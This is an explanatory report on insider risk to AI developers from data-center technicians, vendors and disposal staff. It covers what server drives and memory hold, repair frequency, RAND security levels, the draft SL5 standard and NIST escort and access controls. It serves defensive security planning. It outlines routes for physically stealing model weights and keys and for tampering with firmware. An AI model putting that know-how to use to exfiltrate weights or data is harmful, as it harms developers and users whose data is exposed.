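# Data-center technicians, hardware repair and equipment disposal as insider risks to AI developers

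## What can be carried out of an AI data center, and by whom?

An AI data center is a building full of servers that train AI models and run them for users. Technicians install these servers, replace failed parts, move machines between rooms and sites, and after some years hand them to a firm that resells or shreds them. Everyone who does this work is an insider in the security sense, because they have permission to touch the hardware. Many work for a different company from the one that owns the data. The risk is that one of them will copy, take or alter something the machines hold.

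The most valuable thing on the servers is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model if they have suitable hardware and know its architecture, which RAND (2024) thinks an attacker might infer from the weights. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thiergart (2025) adds in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that a thief can remove the developer's safety training.

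Some developers publish their weights, so nobody gains by stealing them. But their servers still hold training data, users' prompts and documents, and the cryptographic keys that protect everything else.

### What each part holds

An AI server is built around accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training and running models. Each accelerator shares a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The server's ordinary processors have their own working memory, DRAM. Both kinds of memory lose their contents without power, while solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash memory, keep theirs. The table uses the capacities that NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, gives for its eight-accelerator DGX B300 server. The contents it lists are typical and vary with the operator's software.

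| Part | Amount in one server | Typical contents | Without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 8 × 288 GB | Weights in use, users' current requests, training data in process | Loses data |
| DRAM | 2 TB, expandable to 4 TB | Data on its way to the accelerators, keys in use | Loses data |
| Cache SSDs | 8 × 3.84 TB | Local copies of weights, training data and saved training states | Keeps data |
| Boot SSDs | 2 × 1.92 TB | Operating system, logs, settings, sometimes passwords | Keeps data |
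| Management module | 1 replaceable card | Firmware and settings for remote control of the server | Keeps data |

User data reaches HBM when a language model answers a prompt. The accelerator computes intermediate results from the prompt, known as the key-value cache, stores them in HBM, and rereads them for every new word or part of a word. Logs of requests and answers are stored on drives. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that operators often have to keep such logs for security and auditing.

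The master copies of large files are usually kept on separate storage machines. Guo and Tomlinson describe object storage, a large shared pool in which each item has its own identifier, as the backbone of an AI data center, with faster local drives for data in frequent use. To start a model, software reads the weights from shared storage, often by way of the server's own SSDs, and loads them through DRAM into HBM. Each of these places can hold a copy of the weights. During training, the software also writes checkpoints, saved states that contain the current weights and allow a run to resume after a fault.

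Encryption keys can be in a server's working memory (DRAM) even when their long-term storage is elsewhere and very well protected. Well-run operators put the main keys in a dedicated key management system, and many servers have a security chip that protects the keys used to start up securely. But a processor that encrypts or decrypts data in software needs the key in memory while it does so.

### The size of a model and the worth of one drive

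A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. Models of this size exist. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on one in October 2026, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (Willison, 2025) measured the files of another, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, at 958.52 GB. A single 3.84 TB cache drive can hold three copies of a 1 TB model.

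The size depends on the number format. The same model takes 2 TB at two bytes per parameter and half a terabyte at four bits. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of computing services, gives the size of Kimi K3 as 1.56 TB for 2.8 trillion parameters at roughly four bits each. Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish their sizes. RAND's estimate for frontier models in 2024 was in the terabytes, so many of them probably fit on one drive, though the largest may not.

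The model is more scattered in working memory. If 1 TB is split evenly over the eight accelerators of one server, each holds 125 GB, less than half of its HBM capacity. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that joins 72 accelerators into one system, each would hold about 14 GB. A person who pulls out one accelerator has at most an eighth of the model from the server or a seventy-second from the rack, and HBM loses even that without power. To take the full set of eight, the thief would have to remove the whole DGX B300 server, which weighs 168 kg.

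A drive is far easier to take. Server makers design drives to be replaced quickly. The eight-accelerator machine in Supermicro's *SuperCluster B300 Front IO* (2025), for example, has eight hot-swap bays, from which a technician can pull a drive while the server runs. Some kinds of theft are impossible, however, because the weights are so large. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich point out that nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on by word of mouth, as an employee could with an idea. A thief therefore has to move the weights over a network or carry out a physical object.

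One drive may not be enough, because large storage systems rarely keep a big file whole on a single drive. If a system cuts each file into ten pieces, computes four spare pieces to cover drive failures, and stores all fourteen on different drives, a 1 TB weights file leaves 100 GB on each drive. A thief then needs ten of those fourteen drives to rebuild the file. Operators can also spread files across the eight cache drives inside one server, which leaves an eighth of the model on each.

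This arrangement protects weights much better than it protects private data. A model will not run from a tenth of its weights, but a stranger can still read the conversations in part of a chat log. The arrangement gives almost no protection to keys, because a common encryption key is only 256 bits (32 bytes) long and fits inside any fragment.

If the operator's software encrypts a drive and keeps the key on another system, a thief who takes only the drive cannot read the data. Self-encrypting drives, which NVIDIA fits for cache storage, hold the key inside the drive and lock on removal only if the owner has set up a separate credential for unlocking them. Otherwise, they decrypt their contents for the next computer that reads them. NVIDIA lists the boot drives as "software encryptable", so the owner must turn encryption on. Deleting the files before a drive leaves the building is a poor substitute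 for encryption, because flash memory can retain old copies.

### The people with physical access

The developer's or cloud provider's own technicians have the most access. They open servers, swap drives and boards, and know which machines do what. In colocation, where a developer rents space, power and cooling in another company's building, the building operator's staff may do the same jobs on request, a service called remote hands. These staff may have a work order to remove a drive from a machine even if they know little about what the machine contains.

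Manufacturers send field engineers to fix faults that local staff cannot. These engineers bring their own tools and replacement parts and may leave with the failed component, so they have an ordinary reason to carry hardware in and out of the data center.

Cooling and electrical contractors had little reason to go near the inside of a server until liquid cooling brought pipes to the chips. Guards do not normally handle equipment, but they control doors and may watch the cameras, so a dishonest guard is most useful as someone else's accomplice. Couriers and disposal company staff handle the hardware outside the building, away from its cameras and locks. A disposal worker may have several days alone with a pallet of drives.

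Published guidance covers these groups in little detail. Guo and Tomlinson call insider threats a critical risk and say employees, contractors and administrators could abuse their access. But their draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, the supply chain and personnel to a separate NIST effort. IAPS found no security standard specific to AI data centers.

### Four kinds of harm

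Most discussion of AI security focuses on data theft, and the harm depends on what is taken. Model weights are useful to a thief only if the copy is nearly complete, but such a copy stays useful for as long as the model is worth running. Stolen user records do harm in any quantity, and they harm people who never chose the data center or the company that repairs it.

Stolen encryption keys may be more useful to a thief than a stolen drive. A key can decrypt drives that the thief already has, or copies that an accomplice takes later, and a password from a boot drive may give access to storage systems in another building. The owner can limit the loss by changing keys and passwords quickly, but only after noticing the theft, and new keys do not protect data that the thief has already decrypted.

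A technician can tamper with a server without removing any drives. A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, change its settings and update its firmware remotely, even when the operating system is off. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in the BMC, or in the firmware that starts the server, can evade the security software running above it. Some of this code survives a reinstalled operating system and a new hard drive. In the DGX B300, the BMC sits on a replaceable module, so a visit to change it looks like any other repair. Checking the firmware might reveal a compromised module that someone had just brought in, but counting drives and searching bags at the exit would not.

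Thieves can steal equipment for resale without being interested in the data on it. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reported expert estimates of more than $100 million in stolen components since June 2026, while *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the industry's losses at $150 million. Both figures measure the value of equipment. If a stolen machine has already been in service, the thief also gets its drives, and the eventual buyer may be more interested in any data on them than the thief was.

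The same person can cause more than one of these harms, and each calls for different precautions. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive but does not prevent the resale of a stolen accelerator. A tracking tag may help recover the accelerator, but it does not protect against altered firmware.

### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attackers a system should withstand at each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

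- SL1: a system that can likely stop amateurs, including more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: a system that can likely stop most professional attackers who are being opportunistic, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- SL3: a system that can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. RAND includes disgruntled employees, well-resourced terrorist groups and industrial espionage here.
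- SL4: a system that can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, meaning those able to mount more than 100 such operations a year.
- SL5: a system of which one could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this.

RAND's threat model first includes insiders at SL3. RAND explicitly leaves them out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. An SL2 data center has guards and a visitor log, which help keep strangers away from the racks, but SL2 is not meant to stop a technician with a badge and a work order from misusing the visit.

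SL3 does not protect against every insider threat. A state can bribe or extort a repair technician, or place its own candidate in the job, and RAND lists all three as ways to steal weights. The attacker then has both a technician's access and a government's resources. Defending against that requires SL4 or SL5, so a developer prepared for a disgruntled employee may still be unprepared.

In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working toward SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some were well below that. The estimate is a year and a half old and is based on personal contact with the companies, which do not publish their levels. If the estimate was right, a typical developer at the time was only beginning to defend against its own insiders.

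The levels rest mostly on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on how feasible it is to intrude physically or recruit insiders. Still, they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. This supports taking the risk from hardware staff seriously, but it doesn't provide a probability that any one staff member will steal something.

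### Known cases

There appears to be no public case of someone using physical access to hardware to steal a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. It attributes neither to someone removing equipment.

In the closest recent case, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room and plugging it into the television's USB port. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reported the charge. The allegation concerns an engineer, not a hardware repair worker, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he or she had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*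 (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the case as a reason to control employees' access more tightly. Some secrets, such as a description of a training method, are small enough for a recorder to capture, though a terabyte of weights is not.

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Records may list a missing drive as a lost part, with no mention of what was on it. Companies also don't always report the incidents they discover. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

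Thieves may also have had easier targets than data centers. Thiergart said in 2025 that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, and expected companies to move them back into the data center. That would remove many copies from places where they are hard to protect, but the people who repair, move and dispose of servers would then make up a larger share of those with physical access to a copy.

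## How often does AI hardware need hands-on repair?

Technicians open a server in use mostly because a part has failed, so the failure rate largely determines how often people have access to its drives and boards. Operators seldom publish repair counts, but they do publish how often faults interrupt training, because a large job runs on thousands of accelerators working together and one failure can halt them all. Estimating the number of repair visits from these interruptions takes some arithmetic and a fair amount of guesswork.

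### Faults in accelerators

The best-known count comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models. Meta trained the largest model on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 accelerators and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The report gives the GPU share as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%. The percentage is probably wrong, since the listed counts add up to 419.

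Those 220 faults occurred over 16,384 × 54 = 884,736 accelerator-days. The yearly rate is therefore:

220 ÷ 884,736 × 365 ≈ 0.09, or 9% per accelerator

In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, that is about 25 faults a day.

That run is now more than two years old, and some newer figures are higher while others are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. HBM faults and faulty GPU computation caused 205 of its 678 interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, the rate of these faults was roughly 3% per GPU per year, equivalent to about 9 a day in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

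Meta credits the drop in computation faults to work on specific failure modes and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". The isolation complicates the comparison because if automation removes a bad GPU before it stops a job, the fault isn't counted, but someone may still have to replace the part.

The South Korean company Lablup reports a higher rate for a newer accelerator, NVIDIA's B200. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 B200s over 55 days, with 17 failure events, ten of which the GPU driver identified by an error code. Those ten imply a rate of about 13% per accelerator per year, but with so few events, the true rate could easily be half or double that.

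### Drives, optical links and cooling

A failed SSD is more serious than a failed accelerator because the SSD keeps its data. SSDs caused 3 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run and 30 of the 678 in the later Meta job. At those rates, 100,000 accelerators would have between one drive fault every three days and slightly more than one a day. Both counts probably include few failed drives from shared storage machines, because spare copies of the data let training continue after a failure.

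The later count may also be too low. Salpekar and colleagues list another 122 interruptions under PCIe devices, which are parts on the server's main internal connections. Some of these interruptions involved SSDs that a firmware bug had made read-only. The owner can no longer overwrite the data on such a drive, but others may still be able to read it.

Optical links, which carry data between servers as light, fail often in large clusters because there are so many of them. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, and dividing by 100,000 gives one failure about every 26 minutes, or about 55 a day.

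Many network link faults don't need a prompt visit from a technician. OpenAI's training network sends traffic around bad links, and *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes repairing the brief dropouts between its switches as "a very low priority activity". In one job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical transceiver, the plug-in part that converts signals to light, cut throughput by about a quarter for a minute. The job then recovered without anyone removing a server.

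A cable or transceiver holds no weights or user records, so replacing one mainly gives the technician a reason to be at the rack. Network cards, however, usually sit inside the server. Alibaba attributed 9.1% of its training failures to network cards and 6.7% to optics, according to *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on network faults.

New designs may reduce these visits but make each one more intrusive. Some manufacturers now build the optical parts into the same package as the chip. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta data in which such links ran about five times longer between failures than plug-in ones. But the optical parts can no longer be replaced separately, so technicians could have to remove a much larger component if the built-in spares can't cover a failure.

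Published failure counts for liquid cooling are scarce. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in the later Meta job, but that count is a poor guide to newer racks that pipe liquid to every chip.

### From faults to visits

The 25 faults a day from the Llama 3 figures are best read as an upper estimate of accelerator swaps, because many faults can be fixed without replacing the accelerator. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovery from training failures, reports that ByteDance resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs by restarting training on the same hardware, and that the share was 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. These figures cover failures of every kind, but if they held for accelerator faults, between 7 and 19 of the 25 would need more than a restart.

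Even those may not need a new part. Lablup's listed response to each of the ten coded faults in its cluster is a restart, reset or reboot, which an operator can do remotely. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice at Delta, a US academic supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, where engineers clear most serious errors with a reset or reboot and replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to repair their own memory.

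But the figure of 25 also leaves out every other component. Meta attributed about 78% of the Llama 3 interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have 37 such interruptions a day. The same calculation for the later job gives 22. These totals include faults in network cards, power supplies and cables, but only those that stopped a training job.

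IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on failure recovery in systems that run models for users. If the percentages refer to servers, a cluster of 12,500 eight-accelerator servers would have roughly 8 to 21 failures a day.

A reasonable guess is therefore ten to several dozen hands-on repairs a day for 100,000 accelerators. The upper end is especially uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure from any cause every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day, nearly three times what simple scaling from their smaller job would give. Even ten repairs a day adds up to 3,650 a year at a site, any one of which would be enough of an opportunity for a dishonest technician.

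Meta reported that the Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times. There could still have been many repairs, because automation can restart a job on healthy servers while the broken one waits for a technician.

### The steps of a repair

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how repairs are done at Google, where software now diagnoses many faults in NVIDIA GPUs and Google's own accelerators (TPUs). The table follows the paper's sequence of repair steps and adds the trips to fetch and return parts. The last column is an inference about who could be alone with a part if the operator required neither an escort nor a second technician.

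| Step | What happens | Who could be alone with a part |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Monitoring software detects errors and takes the machine out of service | Nobody |
| Remote diagnosis | Software runs hours of stress tests and names the likely faulty part | Nobody |
| Ticket and wait | The machine stands idle until a technician is free | Anyone who can reach the rack |
| Fetching a spare | Someone collects the new part from the store | Store worker or technician, with the new part |
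| Repair | A technician reseats the part (unplugs and reconnects it) or swaps it | Technician, with the whole open server |
| Removal | The technician takes the failed part to storage | Technician, with the old part |
| Retest | Software repeats the tests, and a failure starts another round | Nobody, once the technician has left |
| Escalation | An expert technician or the manufacturer's engineer takes over | Expert or engineer, with the open server |

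Wen and colleagues report that testing can take many hours and that waiting for a technician takes even longer. A server waiting for repair may still have its drives in place, and fewer people will notice if someone disturbs it because it is already out of service.

One fault can lead to several visits. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable units, and Google's procedure for a suspected processor fault is to reseat the processor, replace it if that fails, and then replace the motherboard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an operator that runs a stress test on a repaired server for 2 to 2.5 hours before returning it to use. The test is meant to catch bad repairs and would not necessarily reveal that someone had copied a drive.

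Some machines need attention repeatedly. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job, often because operators had set it aside as slow. In *Guard* (2026), a paper on slow servers, operators treat three returns to triage within a week as enough evidence that a machine needs replacing. Repeated visits to one server may therefore look normal, and when a whole server is removed, its drives may go with it.

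Wrong diagnoses also lead technicians to remove healthy parts. Wen and colleagues describe servers with both memory errors and slow internal connections. Google's older rules triggered repairs for both problems, although faulty memory modules were causing the slow connections. Google's newer software learned to send the memory for repair first. In a live trial, it cut average repair time by 18.3% on H100 machines and 16.1% on a TPU platform.

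Better diagnosis probably reduces exposure, since fewer wrong guesses mean fewer parts removed. The operator can also compare the part identified in the diagnosis with the one the technician removed. This check depends on accurate repair records, and Wen and colleagues note that technicians' actions are occasionally misrecorded. Automated diagnosis covered 93.9% of cases on H100 machines and 82.8% on the TPU platform. People handle the rest, and an expert who takes over a difficult case has more freedom to decide what to remove.

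### Staff shortages and outside companies

Data centers have trouble hiring and keeping the people who do this work. In a survey by Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies and studies data centers, more than half of respondents had difficulty finding qualified candidates, and rival data centers often hired their staff away. In its 2025 staffing survey, 57% of respondents named junior and mid-level operations staff among the roles with the highest turnover (Uptime Institute, 2025). Both surveys cover the industry in general, and operations staff include people who run power and cooling rather than work inside servers.

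High turnover probably adds exposure to insider risk. Managers have less time to get to know new technicians, more former employees know the site's routines, and short-staffed shifts have fewer people to work in pairs. None of this is evidence that staff who change jobs often are more likely to steal. But shortages can also mean fewer repair visits, if operators leave broken machines idle for longer.

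Outside companies bring in more people whom the data's owner did not hire. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists handing a server to its vendor as a normal repair, alongside rebooting and power cycling. Five organizations, including NVIDIA's Korean arm and the storage supplier VAST Data, share the monitoring system at Lablup's site. Shared monitoring does not itself give anyone physical access to the racks, but it shows how many companies may help diagnose one fault.

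Outside staff may be busiest before the first training run. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes connecting hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables in a new cluster, some of which malfunction because of dust from the construction site. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI worked closely with hardware vendors to fix problems such as badly seated cables in its new clusters. At this stage the servers may hold little worth stealing, so the greater concern is that someone could alter equipment that will later hold model weights.

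### Robots and repairs left undone

Meta is testing robots that restart servers and handle network connections at several campuses, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. One worker feared that the robots could take over 80% of the human workload. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) attributes the story to whistleblowers who spoke to *WIRED* and adds that Meta is working with several robotics firms.

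Microsoft researchers have proposed data centers in which software directs robots to make repairs. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, argue that this would shorten repairs and lower the risk of one repair causing further failures. Their prototypes include a robot that handles optical transceivers, but they described the project as "at the very start of this journey".

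Robots that restart servers and plug in cables would reduce the number of people at the racks. They would do less to reduce the visits that pose the greatest risk of data theft, in which someone opens a server and removes a drive. The robots would also need maintenance, possibly by another outside company, and anyone who gained control of their software could tamper with equipment without entering the building.

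Operators can also leave broken machines in place. Microsoft did this in Project Natick, a sealed underwater data center that nobody could enter for two years. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Microsoft credited the nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people who bump equipment or pull the wrong cable. If that explanation is right, some repair visits cause new failures that also need repair.

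Leaving AI clusters unrepaired is expensive. Cui and colleagues estimated that large systems would need 5–20% more capacity to cope with GPU failures, which would cost over $1 million a month in their example. They based this estimate on a system that engineers were still repairing.

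## How are technicians admitted, escorted and watched?

A site with 100,000 accelerators probably needs ten to several dozen hands-on repairs a day, so its operator has to admit technicians and protect the servers by limiting what each of them can do.

Many organizations take their rules from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which labels maintenance controls MA and physical and environmental protection controls PE. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for government agencies, makes some of these controls compulsory for its providers. FedRAMP's *Maintenance Personnel* and *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* contain the current text. The requirements become stricter from Class B to Class D. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, Class B replaces the old Low baseline and Class C replaces the Moderate one. FedRAMP doesn't bind AI developers in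 general, but RAND expects a system at SL4 to match FedRAMP's High baseline.

### From the gate to the rack

Under PE-2, the operator lists everyone allowed into the building, gives them credentials, reviews the list regularly and removes people who no longer need access. Under MA-5, it also lists approved maintenance workers or companies. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel* explains that MA-5 applies to people who work on the computers, and PE-2 to people such as cleaners who work near them. A contractor who fixes cooling pipes inside a server arguably belongs under both.

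A manufacturer's engineer who comes at short notice may be on neither list. NIST guidance reproduced by Open Security Architecture allows temporary credentials for a single visit or a very limited period. The safest version ties the credential to a repair ticket that names the rack, the part and the hours of work. The badge stops working when the ticket closes, and the guard at the exit knows which part to expect. MA-5 and PE-2 don't mention tickets, so the operator decides whether to use them.

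PE-3 requires the operator to check each person's authorization at the door, control entry and exit, and keep a log. The operator must also secure its keys and change them if someone loses one or a keyholder leaves.

The technician may then pass through a mantrap, a vestibule with two doors that don't open at the same time. It prevents tailgating, in which someone follows an authorized person through a door. Security Magazine recommends combining a card, a PIN and a biometric check there.

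Some sites ban personal devices beyond this point so that visitors can't photograph a password or plug a USB stick into a server. The ban complicates repairs because manufacturers' engineers bring their own diagnostic tools. The operator can instead lend them a laptop that never leaves the site.

Inside, an escort stays with the visitor and cameras record the work. Rack locks stop a technician with a ticket for one rack from opening others, and electronic locks also record when each door opened. The locks don't protect the other servers in the rack the technician is allowed to open.

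When a technician leaves, a guard can search their bags and compare any part with the ticket. Security Magazine advises mandatory bag searches on entry and exit. A search on entry could catch a part brought in to tamper with a server. But a drive fits in a pocket, so a bag search alone may miss it.

Someone has to review the logs afterward, and the most useful review compares several records to find a rack that was opened without a ticket or a badge that stayed inside long after the job ended. Data center operators at an Uptime Institute event said they audit site access monthly to comply with US financial law. At ten to forty repairs a day, a monthly audit would cover 300 to 1,200 repair visits, and a stolen drive could have been gone for weeks by the time of the audit.

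FedRAMP makes only some of these steps compulsory:

| Step | What FedRAMP requires, by lowest class | In NIST's catalogue but in no class |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | B: a reviewed list of people with access | Authorization by job or role |
| Identity check | B: a check before entry | Two forms of identification for visitors |
| Interlocking doors | Nothing specific | Vestibules |
| Escort | B: escorts in circumstances the operator defines; C: qualified escorts for maintenance workers without clearance | Unescorted entry only for people with suitable clearance, authorization or need |
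| Cameras | C: alarms and surveillance equipment | Rules for reviewing and keeping video |
| Rack locks | D: separate authorization to reach the systems | Lockable casings |
| Exit search | B: control and records of parts entering and leaving | Checks for data or parts leaving |
| Log review | B: review of entry logs and visitor records; D: automated visitor records | None |

A data center can therefore meet even Class D without searching anyone at the exit, though many operators may do more than the minimum. Heslin and Lawrence (2019), in *Managing data center access*, reported high adoption rates for common security technologies.

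### RAND's physical measures

RAND's recommendations become much stricter at SL4. Each level in the table adds to the one before.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from public areas | Guards and electronic systems on every route; no one person or pair enters without further approval | Several armed guards at all times |
| Outside companies | No access to weights | No access to weights or the protected machines | No further rule |
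| Working alone | No general ban | No general ban once inside | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Devices | Sweeps for unauthorized devices, such as monthly | No phones, laptops or USB sticks near the machines | Cameras, wireless parts and USB ports physically removed or disabled |
| Checks | Sweeps for intruders, such as hourly | Paper and electronic records of every entry | Close inspection of devices, such as weekly |

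RAND's main SL3 measures against insiders limit who can reach the weights through software. The two physical barriers do little to stop a technician who has permission to pass both. SL3 also calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for government contractors that includes supervising maintenance workers who lack authorization. This supervision requirement covers a visiting engineer, but the site's own technician can still be alone with an open server.

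If the SL4 rule on outside companies keeps manufacturers' engineers away from the protected machines, the developer must either train its own staff to repair them or move broken servers out of the protected area, preferably without their drives. RAND lets the developer draw the boundary around anything from a single device to a whole data center. A narrow boundary would let outside engineers work on less sensitive machines nearby.

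The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether the stricter levels are worthwhile. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### The draft SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, the industry group Thiergart co-leads, published version 0.1 of a more detailed standard in March 2026. Current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

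*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires every system with network access to the protected models to be inside a Red Zone, a hardened enclosure modeled on the secure rooms of US intelligence agencies. Developers would also assign each job one of five sensitivity levels. The highest, SenL-5, involves a detailed background questionnaire, interviews with the candidate and references, and a new check every 13 months.

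Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff with SenL-4, must be escorted continuously by someone with SenL-5, and all activities must be logged. Read literally, these rules require at least two authorized staff to be present for a vendor's visit, in addition to the vendor. Every entrance and exit has a mantrap with sensors to detect tailgating.

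The draft is less strict with vendors than RAND's SL4, which keeps them away from the protected machines. The draft's approach is probably more practical, because a developer can't easily train staff for every repair that a manufacturer's specialist can do, but it makes security depend more on the escort.

Having two people in a room is a weaker safeguard than having one watch the other, because technicians working at opposite ends cannot see each other's work. The GCSB, a New Zealand intelligence agency, describes "no-lone-zones" in which at least one other person witnesses every action.

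Version 0.1 has no section for NIST's maintenance controls or its media protection controls, which cover drives and other storage. An SL5 site could still have such rules, because Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a partial overlay on SP 800-53, meaning that it adds to controls organizations should already have. They started with measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chip features, and left the rest to existing high-security baselines. They plan to build the full version on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP High.

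MA-5 would presumably apply through one of those baselines, but the detailed mapping is still to come. For now, the draft covers who may be near a server, but developers have to look elsewhere for most rules on how those people may repair it.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help. The draft allows a developer's own security chief to certify the site, and it is unclear whether that certification means much.

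### When the escort cannot judge the work

A guard who watches a manufacturer's engineer replace a server's management module can make sure that the engineer opens only the right server and doesn't pocket anything. But the guard can't tell whether the new module contains altered firmware, because it would look the same either way. The guard also may not know whether the job requires unplugging a drive.

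NIST partly anticipates this problem. Under its control MA-5, supervisors of unauthorized maintenance workers need technical competence as well as authorization. An addition, MA-5(1), covers workers who lack clearance or aren't US citizens. Before they start, the operator must clear the working memory and remove or disconnect all drives and other permanent storage. If that isn't possible, the operator must have other controls ready.

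Removing the drives protects data better than an escort does, because it works even if the escort doesn't understand the repair. In a DGX B300, the operator would have to remove ten SSDs and might have to supply a clean boot drive for testing. The management module also has storage, which the operator can't remove if the module itself is being repaired. Removing the drives also doesn't stop the engineer from installing a bad part. At Class C, FedRAMP requires the escort but not the removal of storage.

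A technically competent escort would notice more. Someone who has done the same repair knows which covers need to come off and can ask why the engineer is reaching for a drive. But it is hard to find enough of these people.

If each repair takes two hours at the rack, which is a guess, 10 to 40 repairs a day need 20 to 80 hours of escorting, or 2.5 to 10 people on eight-hour shifts. If each employee works 220 days a year, the site needs about 4 to 17 full-time escorts. The true number would be higher because faults occur at irregular times.

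Seventeen escorts would cost about $2.6 million a year, assuming $150,000 each. This is little compared with the cost of the hardware, since 100,000 accelerators cost $2 billion even at $20,000 each. But data centers already struggle to hire qualified staff, and anyone competent to supervise a repair could be doing repairs instead.

Waiting for an escort wastes little of a cluster's capacity. If forty servers a day, each with eight accelerators, stand idle for an extra 24 hours, the cluster loses 7,680 of its 2.4 million daily accelerator-hours, or 0.3%. The loss rises to nearly 3% if each repair idles a whole rack of 72 accelerators. Both figures assume that the training job can continue on other machines.

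Two-person work costs about the same as competent escorting if the second person is also a technician. Unlike ordinary escort rules, it also covers the site's own staff. An attacker then needs to recruit both people or wait for one to stop paying attention. Frequently changing the pairs makes collusion harder, and NIST suggests similar rotation for people who jointly approve sensitive computer commands.

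Some evidence suggests that colleagues sometimes notice when something is wrong. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed concerning behavior before the arrest. That figure covers behavior in general, so we can't infer from it how often an escort would recognize a suspicious repair.

Recording repairs lets an expert check the work later without attending every visit. If a site had 40 repairs a day, each lasting two hours, it would produce 80 hours of video, and one person could watch a random tenth of it in a shift. These random checks may deter technicians who don't know which recordings the expert will choose. But a stolen drive may be far away by the time anyone spots the theft on video.

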